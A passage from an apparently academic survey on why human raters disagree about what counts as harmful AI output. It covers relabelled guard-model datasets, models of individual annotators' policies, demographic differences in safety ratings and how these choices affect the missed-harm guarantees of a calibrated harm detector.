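These figures probably overstate how much the public would agree, because the raters resembled each other. Both *DelegationBench* and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* used students with a background in AI. In the phone study, the two professionals agreed about as often on 40 borderline outputs (85.0%) as on the representative sample (86.1%). The outputs that the study classed as borderline may not be the kind that people disagree about, although 40 outputs are too few to be sure.

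Shang and colleagues cite Klaus Krippendorff's rule that even tentative conclusions need an alpha of at least .667. The *DelegationBench* labels are not reliable enough by that rule. The rule comes from content analysis, where coders are supposed to be interchangeable. That assumption doesn't hold for users with different ideas about what an agent may do, so a low alpha may accurately reflect their disagreement.

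### Relabelling a dataset for guard models

Guard models are harm detectors for text, and developers train many of them on public datasets that give each prompt a single label. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, relabelled part of one such dataset, WildGuardMix. To find difficult cases, they trained three classifiers on a tenth of its training prompts, then selected prompts from the rest with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students labelled these prompts without seeing the original labels. After some prompts were removed, 1,275 remained.

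The new binary label differed from the original for 27.5% of the prompts, changing from safe to harmful for 15.2% and from harmful to safe for 12.3%. Adversarial prompts, which hide a request behind a story or a role, changed from safe to harmful more often (18.7%) than other prompts did (7.0%). These percentages don't apply to WildGuardMix as a whole, because these prompts were selected as the hardest for the classifiers.

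The students also disagreed with each other. On 225 prompts that more than one of them labelled, kappa was 0.55. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, which is likely given how the prompts were selected, two students disagreed on about 22% of prompts. Most of the 27.5% is therefore what one would expect from asking a second person, and it doesn't show that more than a quarter of the original labels on hard prompts were wrong.

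Some of the change does seem to be correction. When Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on the same prompts with the new labels, its average F1 on other test sets (a score that reflects both missed harms and false alarms) rose from 0.800 to 0.811. The gain is small given how many labels were replaced, which would make sense if many of the prompts had no clearly right label.

### What happens to disputed items

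Benchmark builders often remove or settle disputed items before computing results. Before scoring their LLM judge, Chen and colleagues excluded the six runs on which their raters disagreed. Pochampally published every label and did not adjudicate disagreements, but computed agreement only on the 149 scenarios with a majority. In five of the seven scenarios left out, at least one of the student raters wanted the agent to refuse. The students chose "refuse" 23 times across the whole benchmark, but it won the majority in only one scenario. Ferrao and colleagues let raters flag prompts that were too ambiguous to label, and 11.4% of the annotations were excluded, mostly for that reason.

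Leaving out disputed items makes any automatic judge look better. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the LLM judge matched 78.1% of the students' individual labels overall, but 85.2% on the runs where both students agreed. On each of the other 32 runs, one student said safe and the other unsafe, so the judge had to match exactly one of them.

Removing disputed items before calibrating a threshold can push the missed-harm rate well above the limit. In the earlier worked example, the disputed actions score between the harmless and the clearly harmful ones. Two raters label 1,000 actions, and the developer drops the 72 on which they differ. Another 78 disputed actions stay in the set because the raters happened to agree, and 24 of these are labeled harmful. A 1% limit on the remaining 928 actions allows about 9 missed harms, so the threshold lets through 39% of the disputed actions. Once the detector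 is in use, 150 of every 1,000 actions are disputed, and 58 of those get through. A randomly chosen rater would object to 40% of those 58, so the missed-harm rate is 2.3%, more than twice the limit.

Larger panels make this worse. If three raters label each action and the developer keeps only unanimous cases, the rate is 5.6%. A very large panel would identify every disputed action, so the calibration set would contain none of them and the rate would reach about 6.9%. The guarantee fails because the calibration set no longer resembles the actions the detector will be used on. It still holds for actions on which raters would agree, but the detector cannot identify those actions.

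Adjudication keeps the disputed items in the set and replaces the raters' split with one person's ruling. Tang and colleagues, for example, sent their unresolved outputs to a third expert. A threshold based on such labels is valid for the adjudicator's standard, but a lenient adjudicator and a strict one would lead to very different detectors from the same ratings. In the worked example, the adjudicator would rule on 72 of the 1,000 actions, while the 1% limit allows about 10 missed harms in total.

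### Four causes of disagreement

Barbara Plank's 2022 paper *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* proposed the term "human label variation" for differences in labels that arise because people really disagree, because the question is subjective, or because more than one answer is plausible. The term excludes annotation errors. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that only one view can be right.

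An older tradition treats every difference as an error. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene studied five anaesthetists who had judged how fit patients were for a general anaesthetic. Their statistical model assumes that each patient has one true grade, that each doctor has characteristic error rates, and that the doctors' errors are independent of each other once the true grade is fixed. For harm labels, the method runs as follows:

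1. Use the vote shares as a first guess at how likely each action is to be truly harmful.
2. From that guess, estimate how often each rater flags harmful actions and how often they flag harmless ones.
3. Recalculate the probability that each action is harmful, with more weight on the raters who seem accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose one of three raters flags the file deletion as harmful and the other two don't. The first rater flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, while the other two each flag 50% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of all actions are harmful, the odds that the deletion is harmful are (0.05/0.95) × (0.9/0.01) × (0.5/0.99)², or about 1.2 to 1. That is a 55% probability of harm, even though two of the three raters didn't flag the deletion.

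This works well when there is a fact to find, such as whether the agent sent an email to the wrong person. It misleads when the raters' views differ. Suppose 100 raters, each assumed to be right 80% of the time, split 60 to 40 on whether an action is harmless, and the model starts from even odds. The odds in favour of "harmless" come to 4²⁰, about a trillion to one, so the label shows no visible doubt even though the raters were almost evenly divided. The model also treats a minority's different standard as poor work. In the earlier example of a divided pool, a fifth of the raters object to most disputed actions. The model would estimate that these raters raise many false alarms, and would give their objections less weight on every other action too.

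Whether to use the model therefore depends on why the raters disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes: raters who misunderstand the task or do it carelessly, a policy whose wording leaves room for interpretation, and raters with different values. Missing context should count as a fourth cause, since people who share a policy and its values can still assume different facts.

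Each of these appears in the studies above. In three of the twelve *DelegationBench* scenarios that plainly omit a fact the agent needs, most of the students still told it to act, which looks like a slip. Policy can matter more than any difference between raters. When Tang and colleagues kept one agent's outputs fixed and changed only the labelling protocol, the share labelled unsafe rose from 7.5% to 34.0%. In the WildGuardMix study, the students lacked context because they saw a single prompt and had to guess what its writer wanted.

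Values are harder to isolate. In each of twelve *DelegationBench* pairs, the agent proposes the same action for two users, but only one of them has asked for it. For example, one user asks the agent to move a meeting and the other asks it only to check the calendar for conflicts, and the agent proposes moving the meeting in both cases. The share of votes for "act" fell from 80.6% to 52.8% when the user hadn't asked for the action, and the drop for individual students ranged from 8.3 to 58.3 percentage points. The students may differ in how much initiative they want from an assistant, or they may have read the definition of "enough permission" differently. We can't tell which from the labels alone.

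### Annotator Policy Models

Oesterling and colleagues, most of them at Apple, try to recover the reasons from the labels. An Annotator Policy Model is a small, readable model of one rater's habits. They build it in four steps:

1. **List the concepts.** GPT-4o, a language model, goes through a safety dataset and lists the words and phrases that bear on safety. After removing near-duplicates and grouping similar items (bullets and gunpowder become "ammunition"), Oesterling and colleagues had a vocabulary of 483 concepts.
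2. **Mark each text.** A program records which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average. A concept such as "mentions a weapon" describes the content and leaves open whether it is harmful.
3. **Fit one model per rater.** The model predicts that rater's labels from the concepts. It is either a weighted sum with no negative weights or a list of rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are both present". In both versions a text counts as safe until some concept gives a reason to think otherwise.
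4. **Compare the models.** All raters share the same vocabulary, so a program can list the rules that one rater's model contains and another's lacks.

To test the method, they first applied it to LLM judges. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models showed exactly those differences. They also edited texts to remove the concepts that, according to the fitted model, contributed to an "unsafe" label. The judge's label then changed as predicted in most cases, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

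Accuracy was more modest, ranging from 71% to 83% across five LLM judges and two datasets, although the abstract gives it as above 80%. The rule lists missed many harms. For one judge, they caught only 47% of the texts it had labeled unsafe. Because this validation relied on LLM judges and each dataset's published labels, it offers little direct evidence about how well such a model describes one person.

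The human ratings came from DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated. For this data the vocabulary also described how the user and the chatbot behaved, for example "model: changing the subject". Oesterling and colleagues compared each person's model with one fitted to safety experts' labels, and three patterns stood out:

- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even though the chatbot had responded safely. The instructions asked only about the chatbot's response, so this was a misreading of the task.
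- Others objected when the chatbot deflected a harmful remark without refusing or correcting it. The experts counted deflection as safe, but the policy did not say whether it was enough.
- A further group objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics, and the policy was silent on those too.

They also fitted models to the majority label within demographic groups. The model for Millennials contained a rule against responding kindly to a false claim and then changing the subject. The rule applied to a conversation in which a user insisted that the Earth is flat. Older raters were more likely to accept that conversation. Most groups had some such rules, covering conversations that the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. A detector trained on the overall majority would not learn these rules.

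The models produce rules, and the researchers decide whether a rule reflects a misreading of the instructions, a gap in the policy or a different value. For example, a rater who penalises a chatbot for its user's remarks may have misread the instructions, or may believe that a chatbot shouldn't continue such a conversation. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why. The method is probably most useful for choosing which cases to take back to the raters.

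### Telling the causes apart

Developers can separate the causes of disagreement more directly if they collect other information during labelling. At a minimum, this means storing every individual rating with an identifier for the rater.

Repeat ratings measure slips. The developer shows people some of the same actions again a few weeks later and counts how often they change their labels. Suppose they do so on 6% of actions, while two different people disagree on 20%. If slips are independent, the share v of actions on which two people's settled views differ satisfies

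0.20 = 0.06 × (1 − v) + 0.94 × v,

so v is about 16%. Most of the disagreement is then stable. The estimate of slips will be too low if people remember their earlier answers. Dawid and Skene's data already had this feature, as one of the five anaesthetists had assessed every patient three times.

An "unclear" option helps if it has a definite meaning. The flag in the WildGuardMix study covered nonsense, repeated prompts, ambiguity and prompts the rater preferred to skip, so it doesn't show which reason applied. Two boxes would be better, one for "the policy doesn't cover this" and one for "I would need to know more". General confidence scores are less useful. In *DelegationBench*, one student gave the top confidence score of 5 on 155 of 156 scenarios, while another averaged 3.3.

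Raters' reasons are the most informative data and take the most work to collect. Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. A narrower question may avoid some of that problem. Ferrao and colleagues asked raters for one sentence on what the user was trying to achieve, and raters took a median of 57 seconds to write it and choose a label. If two raters describe the same aim but choose different labels, missing context is unlikely to be the cause. Raters who describe different aims may disagree only about what the user wanted, and not about what counts as harm.

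| Cause | What points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The rater changes the label on a second look | Train and check raters, and correct the label |
| Unclear policy | Raters tick "the policy doesn't cover this" or read the same rule differently | Rewrite the rule and relabel the calibration set |
| Missing context | Raters assume different facts | Show raters more, or have the agent ask the user |
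| Different values | Raters agree on the facts and the wording, and stand by their labels | Keep all the ratings and decide whose judgement counts |

If the policy changes, the developer has to relabel the whole calibration set, not just the disputed cases. Otherwise the set mixes labels from two standards, and the guarantee applies to neither. Giving raters extra context also requires relabelling. If the detector doesn't have that context, it will be worse at ranking the actions and will stop more of them.

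Clarifying a policy can mean choosing between values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a vague principle that asks a model to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Any sharper version would favour somebody's understanding of those words. The same is true of a plainer rule. If the policy says that permanent deletion always needs the user's confirmation, raters will label the deleted file alike and kappa will rise. Raters who thought that a request to tidy a folder permits deletion will still think so, but their labels will no longer show it. A developer can keep track of this disagreement by asking raters both whether each action breaks the rule and whether they would have wanted it stopped.

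## How judgements of harm differ between groups of people

When raters disagree because of their values, their judgements may differ by characteristics such as age, ethnicity or country. Developers often recruit raters from one place or one kind of job. If groups judge harm differently, a threshold based on those raters' labels will be consistently too strict or consistently too lenient for any one group that judges differently from them. To measure such differences, researchers need many people from each group to rate the same material, and ordinary labelling projects rarely collect ratings this way.

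### A hundred ratings for one conversation

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents ratings of this kind for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. One part has 990 conversations with 60–70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 raters in the US and India. The other part, DICES-350, has 350 conversations and 123 raters, all in the US, and was used for the Annotator Policy Models described earlier. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve combinations of age group and ethnicity. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 49 belonged to Generation Z.

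Each DICES-350 rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall label "unsafe". The questions covered political views and brand promotion as well as dangerous content, bias and misinformation, so "unsafe" is broader here than "harmful". About 33% of the ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% "safe" and 6% "unsure".

In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 61 of the 104 raters called the reply unsafe, including 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters. A majority of a five-person panel would call it unsafe about 25% of the time if the panel were drawn from people like the White raters, and about 83% of the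 time if it were drawn from people like the Black raters.

Even with 104 ratings, one conversation is weak evidence about groups. If Black and White raters in general were equally likely to object, a gap this large would still appear about once in 50 comparisons. With 350 conversations and several pairs of groups to compare, some gaps of this size would be expected by chance. With the usual three to five raters per item, a group might have only one rater, and nobody could tell whether that rater was unusually strict or the whole group was.

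Combining all 350 conversations helps, but less than you would expect from the number of ratings. The 48 White and Black raters gave 16,800 ratings in total, but some people object far more often than others. Given the spread between individuals that Homan and colleagues estimated, the difference between the two groups' overall rates of "unsafe" has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If the ratings were independent, it would be about 0.7 points. More conversations would barely reduce the standard error, because the uncertainty comes mainly from which people happened to be in each group.

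DICES-350 also has labels from trust-and-safety experts, who disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. A detector that matched the crowd's majority perfectly would therefore miss harm in 30% of all conversations by the experts' standard. Recruiting a more diverse crowd doesn't necessarily produce a stricter standard.

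### Separating group effects from individual ones

Homan and colleagues analysed both parts of DICES together, with 252 raters and about 101,000 ratings, using a Bayesian multilevel model. The multilevel structure gives each rater and each conversation its own term, so 350 ratings from one strict person don't count as 350 independent pieces of evidence. The Bayesian analysis starts from broad assumptions about each quantity and updates them with the data, producing a range of plausible values for every effect.

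In simplified form, the model is

P(rater calls the conversation unsafe) = Φ(c + r + g − t),

where c is how unsafe the conversation seems to people in general, r is how strict the rater is compared with others of the same background, g is the sum of the effects of the rater's groups, and t is a cut-off. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the total into a probability. A second, lower cut-off separates "safe" from "unsure".

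The group effects in the published tables are exponentiated coefficients from a probit model, not odds ratios as labelled. It is more useful to compare the gap between two groups with the spread between individuals in the same group, which has a standard deviation of about 0.9 on the model's scale. The table converts the estimates from the simpler version of the model, which has no combined effects, and compares people who are alike in the other recorded characteristics.

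| First group and second group | Chance that a random member of the first is stricter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 57% | 49–64% |
| Generation Z and Generation X or older | 67% | 63–71% |
| Black and White | 54% | 42–66% |
| Latine and White | 58% | 46–69% |
| East Asian and White | 31% | 21–42% |
| South Asian and White | 81% | 73–88% |
| Indigenous and White | 74% | 57–87% |

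A figure of 50% would mean no difference. Age has a clear effect, with younger raters stricter. One passage in the paper says the reverse, but the tables, plot and discussion all show younger raters as stricter. The gender gap is small and may not exist. The same is true of the gap between Black and White raters across all conversations, although the two groups differed over the lynching reply. Only ten raters were Indigenous.

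South Asian raters differ most from the other groups. Homan and colleagues write that ratings don't clearly vary by ethnicity alone, but they base this on a larger model with combined effects. In that model, the term for an ethnic group describes only the men in the first round of data collection, so it can't show whether ratings vary by ethnicity overall. The simpler model shows clear differences for South Asian and East Asian raters, but it has no term for country, so the South Asian figure may partly reflect a difference between raters in India and in the US.

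The larger model's main result is that the gender gap depends on ethnicity. A random White woman is stricter than a random White man about 58% of the time. The figure is about 73% for South Asian raters and 32% for East Asian raters, so East Asian women tended to be more lenient than East Asian men. The evidence for a gender gap different from that of White raters is stronger for East Asian raters than for South Asian raters, whose interval includes no difference. Homan and colleagues say that East Asian women are 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, but that number comes only from the combined term for gender and ethnicity, so it measures how the gender gap differs between East Asian and White raters, not how East Asian women compare with White men.

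The differences between groups also depend on the material. Among Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% for conversations that experts judged benign to 53% for those they judged extreme. Among White raters, it rose by only 11 points. On DICES-350, which has more unsafe material than the first round of conversations, the model's estimate is about 63% for South Asian raters and 13% for White raters. These exact figures are uncertain because DICES-350 had at most 21 raters of any Asian background. Adding all the combined effects hardly improved the model's predictions.

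The data may understate the differences between groups. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 raters as unreliable, and one warning sign was disagreeing with other raters unusually often. They checked each case by hand, but a sincere person with rare views would show the same sign.

### Images and safety classifiers

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) extended this work to images. Their dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 pairs of a text prompt and the image a model made from it. They recruited 637 raters in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, once for how harmful the image seemed to them and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

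The average differences were small. A woman's rating of harm to herself was higher than a man's with a probability of 0.55, a Black rater's was higher than a White rater's with a probability of 0.57, and a Generation Z rater's was higher than a Generation X rater's with a probability of 0.503. Single ratings are noisier than a person's general strictness, so these probabilities should be closer to 0.5 than those in the table above, but noise alone can't explain why the strong age effect in DICES almost disappears here. For harm to others, the gender and ethnic differences were smaller, with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.53. People seem to agree somewhat more about what offends others than about what offends them personally.

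Rastogi and colleagues also measured whether members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. They used an index from *GRASP* (2023), a method for analysing group disagreement that its developers applied to DICES-350 and to a large offensiveness dataset from several world regions. The index divides agreement within the group by agreement between the group and everyone else. Black raters from Generation Z had the highest value, 1.39, while women as a whole had 1.04. But reliability across all raters was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect. If Black Generation Z raters agree with outsiders at about that level, their agreement with each other is about 0.33, which means that even the most cohesive group disagreed a lot internally.

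Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters to see how the pool they are drawn from changes the final label. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latine and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else passed. That is about 6% of the category, which is a lot if the limit on missed harm is 1%. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, because each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image. Repeated draws of five therefore kept returning nearly the same people, and any six people chosen at random would flag some images that others pass.

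They then compared the diverse raters with two automatic safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, and with the majority vote of raters trained in a safety policy. LlavaGuard called 34% of the pairs unsafe, ShieldGemma 25% and the policy raters 24%. All three passed 307 of the 450 bias images. Measured against the diverse raters, all three missed more harm in the bias category than in the others, although ShieldGemma also did poorly on violent images.

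This is good evidence that the classifiers apply a different standard from the diverse raters, but weaker evidence that demographics are the reason. The diverse raters answered an open question about harm, and the comparison used the higher of their two scores, while the classifiers and the policy raters applied written rules. Nobody recorded the policy raters' demographics. The dataset also contains many of the images where the policy raters' majority vote of "safe" was most likely to look like a failure to spot harm, because Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to pairs that two of the five policy raters had called "unsafe", then to pairs that one had.

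### What a person's group says about that person

Earlier studies of toxic comments also found differences between groups. According to Aroyo and colleagues, Nitesh Goyal and colleagues (2022) found that African American and LGBTQ raters each differed significantly in their toxicity ratings from people in neither group. Homan and colleagues report that Maarten Sap and colleagues (2022) found a link between raters' backgrounds and beliefs and how they rated anti-Black posts, and a weaker link for vulgar posts or posts in African American English.

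A difference between groups may be a poor guide to any one member's judgements, and assuming otherwise is the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues found that giving a toxicity model the raters' demographics did not significantly improve its predictions of their individual labels. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini found in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) that a rater's own past ratings predicted new ones better than demographics did. The DICES estimates are consistent with these findings, since they imply that someone who used gender to guess which of two raters was stricter would be right 57% of the time.

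Several newer models do benefit from raters' demographics. DiADEM (2026) learns how much weight to give each demographic axis, such as age or ethnicity, when making a prediction. It combines the weighted demographics with the text, so an axis can matter for one conversation but not another. Training penalises errors in the predicted amount of disagreement on an item, as well as wrong labels. On DICES and a dataset of political offence, DiADEM did substantially better than LLM judges and other neural models.

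Three other studies had similar results. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, improved toxicity predictions for groups using only raters' group membership. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2026) reports that its demographic model performed best on datasets with a lot of disagreement. Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues found in a 2025 competition (*McMaster at LeWiDi-2025*) that combining demographic factors helped on four tasks, though a single factor sometimes did best.

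These results conflict with those of Orlikowski and colleagues less than they seem to. Predicting a group's ratings, or which items will divide people, is easier than predicting one person's ratings, because individual quirks average out. A model's predictions can also improve if it learns that raters' ethnicity affects how they judge a joke about lynching, even if ethnicity rarely matters for other items.

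Demographics also look more informative in DICES-350 than they are. Its 104 raters fall into up to 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, or three to four people per combination, and fewer once education is added. A demographic profile therefore nearly identifies a person. A model trained on someone's ratings of 300 conversations can learn that person's habits through the profile and use them to predict the other 50 ratings. Only a test on raters left out of training would show how much the model had learned about groups.

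The dispute matters less for a harm detector than it might seem, because a missed-harm rate for young raters is an average and can be high even if age poorly predicts any one rater's judgements. But demographics are a poor substitute for asking people what they think, and balancing a panel by age and ethnicity doesn't ensure that it covers the range of views. The rules that Annotator Policy Models extract from each rater's labels are closer to what a developer needs to know.

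### Whose ratings language models resemble

Many developers use LLM judges to label calibration data, so it matters whose judgements these models reproduce. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models on judging how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. They compared each model's probabilities over a five-point scale with the ratings of people from different groups, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. When not told whose view to take, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. The gap between their similarity to White raters and their similarity to Black raters averaged 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.089 for models without that training. The models matched men and women about equally well.

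Telling a model to answer as a member of a group often made its ratings less similar to that group's. On offensiveness, telling instruction-trained models to answer as a Black rater reduced their similarity to Black raters by 0.074. Black raters had given scores 0.052 above the average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the instruction to answer as a woman raised the models' scores by 0.039. The models seem to have learned to expect these groups to take more offence than they do. Each text had only about six ratings, so there were few from any one group, but Occhipinti and colleagues found the same pattern in checks designed to allow for this.

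In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to compare human raters with models. They ran four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets about abusive language. For each label, they calculated a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the label fits the model's probabilities. They summarised each human rater by the three quartiles of the scores for that rater's labels. The "ghost annotator" is the same summary for the model, computed only on texts where the model's label matched no human rater's. They then ranked the raters of one dataset by similarity to the ghost annotator and counted the members of each demographic group in the most similar quarter.

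If group membership made no difference, about 25% of each group would be there. When the ghost was built from any of the three other datasets, the figure was 21–22% for men aged 18–30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and 28–29% for women aged 30–50 from Oceania. Lai and colleagues call this a robust misalignment and suspect a bias in the text that all such models are trained on.

The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The Sub-Saharan group included 169 men, so chance alone would move their figure by about 3 points in either direction, roughly the size of the gap. When Lai and colleagues built the ghost from the same dataset as the raters, the pattern changed from model to model, and for the largest model the figure for these men was 27%. The nearly identical results across the other datasets and models could mean that the models share a bias, or that the measure hardly depends on the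 model. The quartiles don't record which text each score belongs to, so two people who objected to entirely different posts could have the same summary.

*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) replaces human raters with simulated ones. Its dataset, Demo-SafetyBench, contains 43,050 prompts, each paired with a demographic profile. One language model sorted prompts from DICES into safety topics, another wrote extra prompts for rare topics, and three more were shown the profiles and rated the prompts. The best of these raters was highly consistent (0.87, where 1 is perfect), and its scores depended little on the profile (a sensitivity of 0.12).

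The simulated raters hardly respond to the demographic profiles they are given, and Naseem and colleagues take this as a sign that the evaluation is demographically robust. But they collected no new human ratings, so their results measure how consistent the models are, not whether the models match any real group. If people of different backgrounds do judge safety differently, the simulated raters are missing those differences. The benchmark's size is also misleading, because the 43,050 rows in DICES-350 list each of its 350 conversations once for each of 123 raters. The attached profiles describe these raters, not the people who wrote the prompts.

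Simulated groups have matched real ones only moderately at best in studies that compared them. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small model to rate the DIVE images as a member of each group. The rank correlation between its ratings and that group's ratings was about 0.23, compared with 0.02 when the instructions named no group. The increase was similar for every group, so the longer instructions may have made the model better at the task in general. To show that the model had learned something about groups, researchers would need to find that its ratings "as a Black woman" match Black women's ratings better than its ratings "as a White man" do. For now, simulated raters can suggest which items may divide people, but they can't supply the labels needed for a guarantee about a group.

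### Meeting the limit for the pool but not for a group

Moderate differences between groups can become large ratios when the limit on missed harm is low. Suppose a detector lets almost everything through, all the conversations are about equally borderline, and a random rater from Generation X or older would call 1% of them unsafe. By the DICES estimates, a random member of Generation Z with the same gender, ethnicity and education would call about 2.9% unsafe. Under the same assumptions, a rate of 1% among White raters corresponds to 6.8% among South Asian raters, and a rate of 1% among men corresponds to 1.5% among women.

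Individuals differ even more than groups do. In the group of older raters that averages 1%, a typical member would object to about 0.1% of the conversations, while someone two standard deviations stricter would object to about 9%. Most of the missed harm in that average comes from a small number of strict people, and demographic labels won't identify most of them.

How far a group's rate can exceed the limit depends on the standard of harm and the group's size. If the standard is a random rater's label, the pool's missed-harm rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by size:

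pool's rate = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …,

where w is a group's share of the pool and R is its missed-harm rate. A 1% limit for the pool therefore allows a group that makes up 20% of the pool a rate of up to 5%, and a group that makes up 5% of it a rate of up to 20%. Under a majority vote there is no such cap, and in the earlier example of a divided pool the smaller group's rate was 25 times the measured one.

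The pool in these formulas is the raters, whose make-up may differ from that of the users. If a group has no raters, its w is zero and the limit places no bound on its rate. This can easily happen with agents, since the agent benchmarks discussed earlier had two or three raters per item, too few to compare groups. The evidence on groups above comes from conversations, comments and images instead. Young and old users, or users in India and the US, may well differ over whether a request to tidy a folder permits deleting a file, but their ratings of a chatbot's remarks don't show by how much.

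## Choosing whose judgement the detector is calibrated to

When people disagree about harm because their values differ, a developer can't decide whose judgement to use by collecting more data. The developer can apply several standards of harm to the same ratings and get a mathematically valid guarantee from each, so the reasons for preferring one have to come from outside the statistics.

| Standard of harm | For | Against |
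|---|---|---|
| An expert rules under a written policy | Consistent, and outsiders can read and criticise the policy | The policy's writers choose the values, and every policy has gaps |
| The majority of a pool decides | Simple, and one careless rater rarely changes the label | Outvotes a minority however strongly it objects |
| A minimum share of raters objects, such as 10% | A developer can match the share to the cost of a missed harm | Needs dozens of ratings per action |
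| Any rater objects | Overlooks almost nobody's concern | One slip counts as harm, and larger panels make the standard stricter |
| The most concerned group objects | Protects people whom the pool outvotes | Some group will often object by chance |
| A chosen jury decides | Makes the choice of people explicit | Whoever picks the jury can pick it to get a result |
| The user, or the people affected, decide | Those who bear the harm define it | Their interests can conflict |

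Two of these standards need more ratings than developers usually collect. If 10% of a pool would object to an action, a panel of five contains no objector 59% of the time, so it can't reliably detect a 10% share. Even a panel of 30 contains none 4% of the time. Relying on the most concerned group has the opposite problem, because a small panel can show a majority objecting when most of the group wouldn't. If 30% of the people in each of ten groups would object, and five raters from each group vote, at least one of the ten panels will have a majority for "harmful" 83% of the time, even though the groups don't differ.

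### Asking for a view or for a ruling

Labels also depend on the instructions raters are given. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. Under descriptive instructions, raters give their own view, so the labels work like survey responses. Under prescriptive instructions, raters apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, so the labels should all reflect the view of whoever wrote the rule.

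One experiment compared raters' personal judgements with judgements based on detailed guidelines. Three groups of 20 raters labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful, another applied detailed guidelines on hate speech, and a control group had only a short definition.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
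| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters given the short definition agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their own views, and both groups tended to be split on the same posts. A developer who gives raters one sentence on what counts as harm has therefore probably collected personal opinions, even if they are documented as policy labels.

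Röttger and colleagues don't think either kind of instruction is better in itself. A company that has to enforce a content policy needs labels that follow it, and disagreement then suggests that a rater made a mistake or the rules have a gap. But good rules are hard to write. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Asking for personal views avoids that work, but a representative picture can take dozens or hundreds of raters per example, and it is hard to tell a sincere minority view from a mistake.

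The instructions given to raters limit which standards the detector can be calibrated to. Standards based on a majority, a minimum share of raters or a group's objection are meaningful only if raters gave their own views. If raters were applying a rule instead, their votes mostly measure how clear the rule is.

Even with good guidelines, labels rarely record which guideline led to them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters report the guideline along with the label. This would save work when a developer drops a clause from the policy, because only the examples labelled harmful under that clause would need new labels. If the developer adds or tightens a clause, they would still have to recheck every example labelled harmless, since any of them could now count as harmful.

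One option, which may seem more objective, is to ask raters only for facts and let a program apply the rule. For example, raters would report whether the agent permanently deleted a file and whether the user had named that file, and the program would work out whether this breaks the policy. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this approach with invented codes for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and forum comments. They used 2,000 images or texts for each code. For each image or text, 20 people judged whether it broke the code, and another 20, who hadn't seen the code, reported whether it had the features that the code prohibits.

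The factual answers implied more violations in all four settings. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. The difference remained when the people reporting facts knew the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Models trained on the factual labels also found too many violations. People seem to excuse some cases that fit a rule's wording, and a checklist doesn't allow for these exceptions. A harm detector calibrated on such a checklist would be more cautious than its raters would want, and raise more false alarms.

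### Strict and lenient labels for the same records

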